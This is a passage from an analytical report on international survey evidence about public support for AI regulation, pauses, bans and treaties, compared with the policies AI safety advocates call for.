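Some people already seem to hold both kinds of worry. The Seismic Foundation sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes. One group, which it calls World Guardians, is somewhat older and more affluent, and likely to vote and sign petitions. In this group, 57 per cent worried about AI making decisions in warfare, 54 per cent about AI making decisions in politics, and 49 per cent about AI replacing human relationships. A second group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, use AI eagerly but fear for their jobs.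 The Foundation estimates that the two groups contain about 51 million people, or roughly a tenth of the adults in the five countries. It picked them out partly because they were unusually willing to take political action, which makes them a good first audience for a campaign but means their views are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

How much the public and AI safety advocates want the same remedies depends on the worry. A parent who fears for their children and an advocate can both want a company to prove that a system is safe before selling it, and the same goes for someone who fears criminal misuse. The remedies for job loss overlap much less. An AI system that passes every safety test and always follows instructions could replace more workers than an unreliable one, because employers would trust it with more of the work. In the King's College London survey, more than half of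 the public supported guaranteed retraining for displaced workers, and more than half supported funding retraining through a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Neither policy would help prevent an AI system from escaping human control.

Slowing AI down could help both workers and safety advocates, though they might later disagree about when to speed up again. Jobs were the strongest theme in the message test, so concern about jobs could bring the advocates the most supporters. But the remedies for job loss may have less in common with what the advocates want than the remedies for any other worry.

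## Support for regulation, pauses and international limits

AI safety advocates and people who have never worried about extinction both support some policies, such as safety testing, labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for harm. The advocates are much more distinctive in calling for a pause, a ban on superintelligence, a limit on the computing power companies can use to train AI, and a treaty applying such limits worldwide.

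Support for the shared policies is weak evidence of support for the others, because people can want rules for a product without wanting less of it. For example, someone who wants lifts inspected may want this because she relies on them herself, and she isn't asking builders to stop putting up towers.

### Rules that most people accept

Large majorities in most countries want AI regulated. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that across 47 countries 70 per cent of people thought regulation was necessary, 17 per cent thought it wasn't and 13 per cent were unsure. India was the only country without a majority, at 48 per cent. Elsewhere the share ranged from 57 per cent in the United Arab Emirates to 86 per cent in Finland. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of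 Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

Labelling is even more popular. Between 86 and 88 per cent supported each of three measures against AI-generated misinformation: laws to stop it spreading, stricter fact-checking by news and social media companies, and ways for people to detect AI-generated content. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, 79 per cent thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI.

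The Melbourne researchers also asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. 84 per cent said they would be more willing if its accuracy and reliability were monitored, and 82 per cent if there were clear accountability when something went wrong. Independent audits are among the advocates' main demands. Assurance by an independent third party ranked last of the eight options, but 74 per cent still said it would make them more willing to trust a system.

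A survey question about what would increase people's trust in AI measures support for rules that help AI spread. The University of Melbourne and KPMG recommend effective regulation partly because it could "underpin AI adoption". People who thought existing rules were adequate tended to trust and use AI more. A bank clerk in Lagos and an AI safety advocate might both agree that regulation is necessary, the clerk so that she can rely on AI at work and the advocate so that companies build it more slowly.

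Support for regulation also seems to be a poor measure of how alarmed people are about AI. In 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought regulation was necessary stayed at 71 per cent. Over the same period, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50 to 41 per cent, and concern about the risks rose in nine of the countries. If people wanted regulation mainly because AI frightened them, support for it should have risen.

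In Germany, Bitkom found 85 per cent in favour of stricter rules for especially powerful AI, while 45 per cent chose a pause in the Politico poll. Together, the polls suggest that at least roughly 40 per cent of Germans wanted stricter rules but did not choose a pause. The polls used different samples and questions, but the gap is too large for those differences to matter much.

### Necessary, but perhaps already in place

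People who call regulation necessary may think their country already has enough of it. In the Melbourne survey, 70 per cent thought regulation was necessary and 43 per cent thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. These figures add up to 113 per cent, so at least 13 per cent held both views.

Regions differ much more on whether current rules are adequate than on whether regulation is necessary. The table shows the percentage who thought current rules were adequate, with medians calculated from the results for each country.

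| Region | Countries | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 29 | 23 (Finland, New Zealand) | 36 | 52 (Latvia) |
| Latin America | 6 | 39 (Argentina) | 44 | 54 (Brazil) |
| Asia | 5 | 23 (Japan) | 52 | 73 (India) |
| Middle East | 4 | 36 (Israel) | 59 | 68 (Saudi Arabia, UAE) |
| Africa | 3 | 52 (South Africa) | 67 | 70 (Nigeria) |

In Nigeria, at least 57 per cent thought regulation was necessary and 70 per cent thought the current rules were adequate, so at least 27 per cent must have thought both. An advocate can say that most Nigerians surveyed want AI regulated, but not that most want stricter rules. In India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, majorities thought there was already too much regulation.

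Of all respondents, 83 per cent were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. The figure was 95 per cent in the Czech Republic, where the European Union's AI Act applies. Because so few respondents knew of any rules, opinions on whether the rules are adequate probably reflect trust in government, or in AI, more than the rules themselves.

The survey ran online, and Stanford HAI notes that its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. Differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education, but that adjustment can't show what people who are offline think.

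When the researchers asked who should regulate AI, 76 per cent of respondents chose international law. They could agree with several options, however, and most weren't particular about who did the regulating. Regulation by a combination of industry, government and existing regulators had the support of 71 per cent, the government or existing regulators 69 per cent, the AI industry itself 65 per cent, and a dedicated independent regulator 64 per cent. At least 41 per cent must have wanted both international law and regulation by the industry, so the 76 per cent figure doesn't show that respondents preferred a treaty to other kinds of regulation.

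The questions were also about particular applications of AI. A respondent could want international standards for software that helps doctors make decisions, yet have no view on whether companies should build superintelligence.

### Whom people trust to regulate

A pause or a treaty would need someone to enforce it, and people disagree about who could. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries surveyed that year. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 34 per cent distrusted it. The medians for the United States were 37 per cent trust and 48 per cent distrust, and those for China were 27 per cent trust and 60 per cent distrust.

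When Pew Research Center asked the same question in 12 other places in 2026, China came first with a median of 43 per cent, followed by the United States with 35 per cent and the EU with 34 per cent (*Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026). This doesn't mean that trust in China rose, because more than half of the countries in the 2025 survey were Western and none of the 12 places in 2026 was.

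People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China the most. Singaporeans trusted China and the EU more than the United States. The United States was the most trusted only in the Philippines. In the earlier survey, Poushter and colleagues also found that people in Indonesia and South Africa were more likely to trust China than the United States.

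Much of this trust reflects people's general opinion of a country and has little to do with AI. In Peru, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Few Peruvians have probably compared Chinese and American rules for training large models. But these general opinions could still decide whether people accept a treaty, so a proposal from the United States or the European Union may need different sponsors to win support in Bangladesh or Malaysia.

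People mostly trust their own country more to regulate AI, with a median of 55 per cent in 2025 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). In 2026 about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Gallup found that 64 per cent of Bangladeshis had never heard of AI, so at least four in ten seem to trust their country to regulate something they hadn't heard of before the survey. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but most of that trust must be trust in the country generally.

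Results also vary widely between pollsters. In 2026, about 40 per cent or fewer of people in Chile, Colombia and Peru told Pew that they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. A year earlier, between 61 and 67 per cent of people in the same countries told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Opinion may have changed, but differences in samples and wording probably explain more of the gap. Neither survey is a reliable basis for predicting how Chileans would respond to a new AI law.

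### The pace of development

The best recent evidence on public opinion about the pace of AI comes from the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September with 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

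Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought AI development was too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The parties agreed much more about keeping AI under human control, which about eight in ten adults thought should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Few people seem likely to oppose that goal, but respondents didn't rate every goal so highly. Only about half gave promoting technological innovation the same importance, according to the Los Angeles Times.

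On this evidence, a large majority of Americans agree with the advocates that the government should prevent loss of control. The result doesn't show how likely they think it is, or what they would give up to avoid it. About as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, so a slower pace might appeal to him because of either jobs or loss of control.

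People can also think AI is moving too fast without trusting politicians to slow it down. In the same poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, more than trusted either party over the other. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, a survey covering every US state, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that the largest group, 41 per cent, said not far enough, while 27 per cent said too far and about a third weren't sure.

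### What predicts support for a slowdown or a ban

Americans were open to drastic limits on AI before the recent security incidents. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey questioned nationally representative samples in 2021 and 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 per cent in 2023 supported banning AI smarter than humans, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute later proposed. In the same year, 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good or bad experiences.

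An AI system could escape human control without being sentient. The higher support for a ban on sentient AI suggests that some respondents were reacting against humanlike machines in general, or against anything that sounded sinister, more than endorsing the advocates' argument about extinction.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, examined who supported these policies, using 1,099 responses from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with each policy from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint. Agreement averaged 4.90 for government regulation to slow AI development, 4.88 for public campaigns to slow it, 4.66 for a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 4.64 for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems.

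On average, Americans leaned towards all of these policies, though not strongly. Support for slowing AI differed little from support for banning the data centres, which is surprising because a ban would be far more disruptive. Many respondents may not have distinguished between the policies, or known what a data centre was for. Data centres have since become an issue in American election campaigns, so the same question might get quite different answers now, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

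The survey allows a check on acquiescence, since it also asked respondents whether they *opposed* regulation that slows AI. Consistent answers would have averaged 8 − 4.90 = 3.10 on that statement, and the actual average was 3.40. Reversing the second answer gives 8 − 3.40 = 4.60, and averaging the two versions cancels out a steady tendency to agree:

$$\frac{4.90 + 4.60}{2} = 4.75$$

Acquiescence therefore seems to have raised the first figure by only about 0.15 points. It can't explain why Americans leaned towards a slowdown.

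Bullock and colleagues then estimated how well different attitudes predicted support, controlling for age, gender, income, politics and other characteristics. The figures below show the change in support, in standard deviations, when an attitude rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the model stays the same.

| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
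| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor. This favours the advocates less than it may seem to, because only one of the four statements the researchers used to measure perceived risk was about extinction. Respondents agreed most that AI may harm future generations (5.07) and people in the United States (4.94), and less that it may harm them personally (4.39). "AI is likely to cause human extinction" averaged 3.86, just below the midpoint. The average American in 2023 thus leaned slightly against thinking extinction likely but still leaned towards the bans, so for many people some other harm must have been enough reason to support them.

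On its own, trust in government had almost no relationship with support for a slowdown (a correlation of −0.05). People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and trusting companies goes with less support for limits. When trust in companies and AI systems is held constant, people with more trust in government are more supportive of a slowdown. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the finding may mean that people back a slowdown when they think a government could carry one out.

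If so, low trust in government is a problem for the advocates in the United States. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries. People in many Asian countries trust their governments much more, but other attitudes there could reduce support for a slowdown. In the Melbourne survey, 84 per cent of people in emerging economies had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 64 per cent in advanced economies. The American model may not hold in countries such as Indonesia, but if it did, greater trust in companies and lower concern would offset at least part of the effect of trusting the government.

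### When the question names a cost

The AIMS statements mentioned no drawbacks. The Politico poll mentioned falling behind in AI as a drawback, and majorities in several of its six Western countries still accepted it for the sake of safety.

The AP-NORC poll offers weaker evidence on the same point. Slightly under half of Americans thought competing with China should be a highly important goal of AI policy, compared with eight in ten for human control. But respondents rated each goal separately, and at least a quarter must have considered both highly important. They didn't have to choose between the two goals, although their choice matters most if a pause would let China catch up.

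Many Americans would also have trouble judging what they might lose from a pause. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, from June 2026, 33 per cent of respondents weren't sure which country was more advanced in developing AI. Someone who thinks the United States is far ahead may consider a pause an acceptable risk, while someone who thinks China leads may consider it reckless or see no lead left to protect.

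In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos presented a different drawback of regulation, the loss of benefits from AI. It asked people whether it was more important to use AI to advance science, medicine and other fields, or to use regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Stanford HAI reports that 58 per cent chose innovation and 41 per cent regulation.

Innovation led by 71 to 29 per cent in Nigeria, 70 to 30 in South Korea, 67 to 33 in Japan, 66 to 34 in Mexico and 62 to 38 in Brazil. The United States was more evenly divided, at 53 to 44. Median support for innovation was 54 per cent in the 11 Western countries and 64 per cent in the other 10. This supports critics who say that people outside the West have, or at least believe they have, more to lose from limits on AI.

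India and South Africa are exceptions to that pattern, with small majorities in both putting regulation first. The Indian result is odd because India was the only country in the Melbourne survey where fewer than half thought regulation was necessary. Perhaps Google's question made regulation sound like protection for threatened industries, and Indians who worry about work found that more appealing than regulation in the abstract.

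The same wording makes the survey a poor test of the advocates' policies. Respondents who feared loss of control had no suitable answer, because neither option mentioned safety. The word "medicine" also makes innovation more attractive. A campaign group could probably get the opposite result by asking people to choose between "keeping AI under human control" and "protecting the profits of technology companies". The survey does show that a majority for regulation can shrink or disappear when people have to weigh regulation against something else they want.

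### Agreements between countries

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier survey of 400 American voters. More than half wanted international treaties and organisations to manage the risks of advanced AI, while about 26 per cent favoured technology companies. The voters preferred a slower pace of AI development than 120 AI experts did, though the researchers had emailed some 8,000 experts to recruit those 120.

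In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv tested which features make a specific international agreement on AI more attractive. Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 45,135 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China.

Respondents saw proposals for international AI agreements in pairs and chose the one they preferred. The proposals varied at random in four ways:

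- how many of the world's 195 countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160)
- who wrote the proposal (the United Nations, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil)
- who enforced it (a global system, a group of countries, each country at home, or nobody)
- what it covered (user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general).

Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. If a feature made no difference, respondents would choose proposals containing it about half the time. A higher share means that the feature made proposals more appealing, because the other features were assigned at random.

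People most strongly preferred agreements with many members, and they supported some forms of enforcement. Gallego and colleagues also found a preference across the six countries for agreements proposed by the United Nations. That preference fits Pew's finding that people disagree about which power to trust. Chinese and American respondents would probably object to each other's government writing the rules, and a UN proposal would avoid that.

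The preference for broad, enforced agreements suggests that people care whether other countries comply, but the experiment varied how many countries joined, not which ones. An agreement among 160 countries would do little to slow the most powerful AI systems if the United States and China stayed out, while an agreement between those two alone might do a great deal. A more informative experiment would tell some respondents that both had signed and accepted inspections and others that one had refused, then compare how many in each group still wanted their own country to take part.

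None of the proposals called for a pause or a limit on computing power, or described what people would lose. Respondents also had to pick one proposal from each pair, even if they disliked every international agreement. When respondents rated the proposals individually, Gallego and colleagues found considerable support, somewhat higher among young and highly educated people.

The experiment gives another reason not to assume that people who fear a risk will support a remedy for it. When asked to rank seven risks, including existential risk, people most often put autonomous weapons or job displacement first. Yet they supported agreements about data protection more than agreements about weapons or jobs. Gallego and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that people may expect governments to have more success with privacy. If so, someone could be terrified of losing control of AI and still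 not support a treaty to prevent it, because they doubt the treaty would work.

### Which publics have answered

Surveys have covered regulation far more widely than the advocates' own policies. The Melbourne survey covered state regulation in 47 countries, and *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024), from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, covered it in 21. The table shows who was asked about each policy in the main surveys discussed here.

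| Policy | Western publics | Other publics |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation in general (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | 29 countries | 18 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and South Korea |
| Innovation or regulation (Ipsos for Google) | 11 countries | 10 countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and South Korea |
| Features of an international agreement (Gallego and colleagues) | Germany, UK, US | China, India, Japan |
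| A pause (Public First, YouGov) | Canada, France, Germany, Spain, UK, US | None in these polls |
| A ban on AI smarter than humans, or on large data centres (AIMS) | US | None in this survey |

These polls therefore don't support an advocate who tells a United Nations meeting that Nigerians want a pause. The closest evidence from Nigeria is also unfavourable to that claim. Most Nigerians in the Melbourne survey thought the existing rules were adequate, and Nigerians in Google's survey were the most keen on innovation of the 21 publics. Both surveys reached Nigerians online, and neither asked whether companies should stop building more powerful systems until someone can show they are safe.
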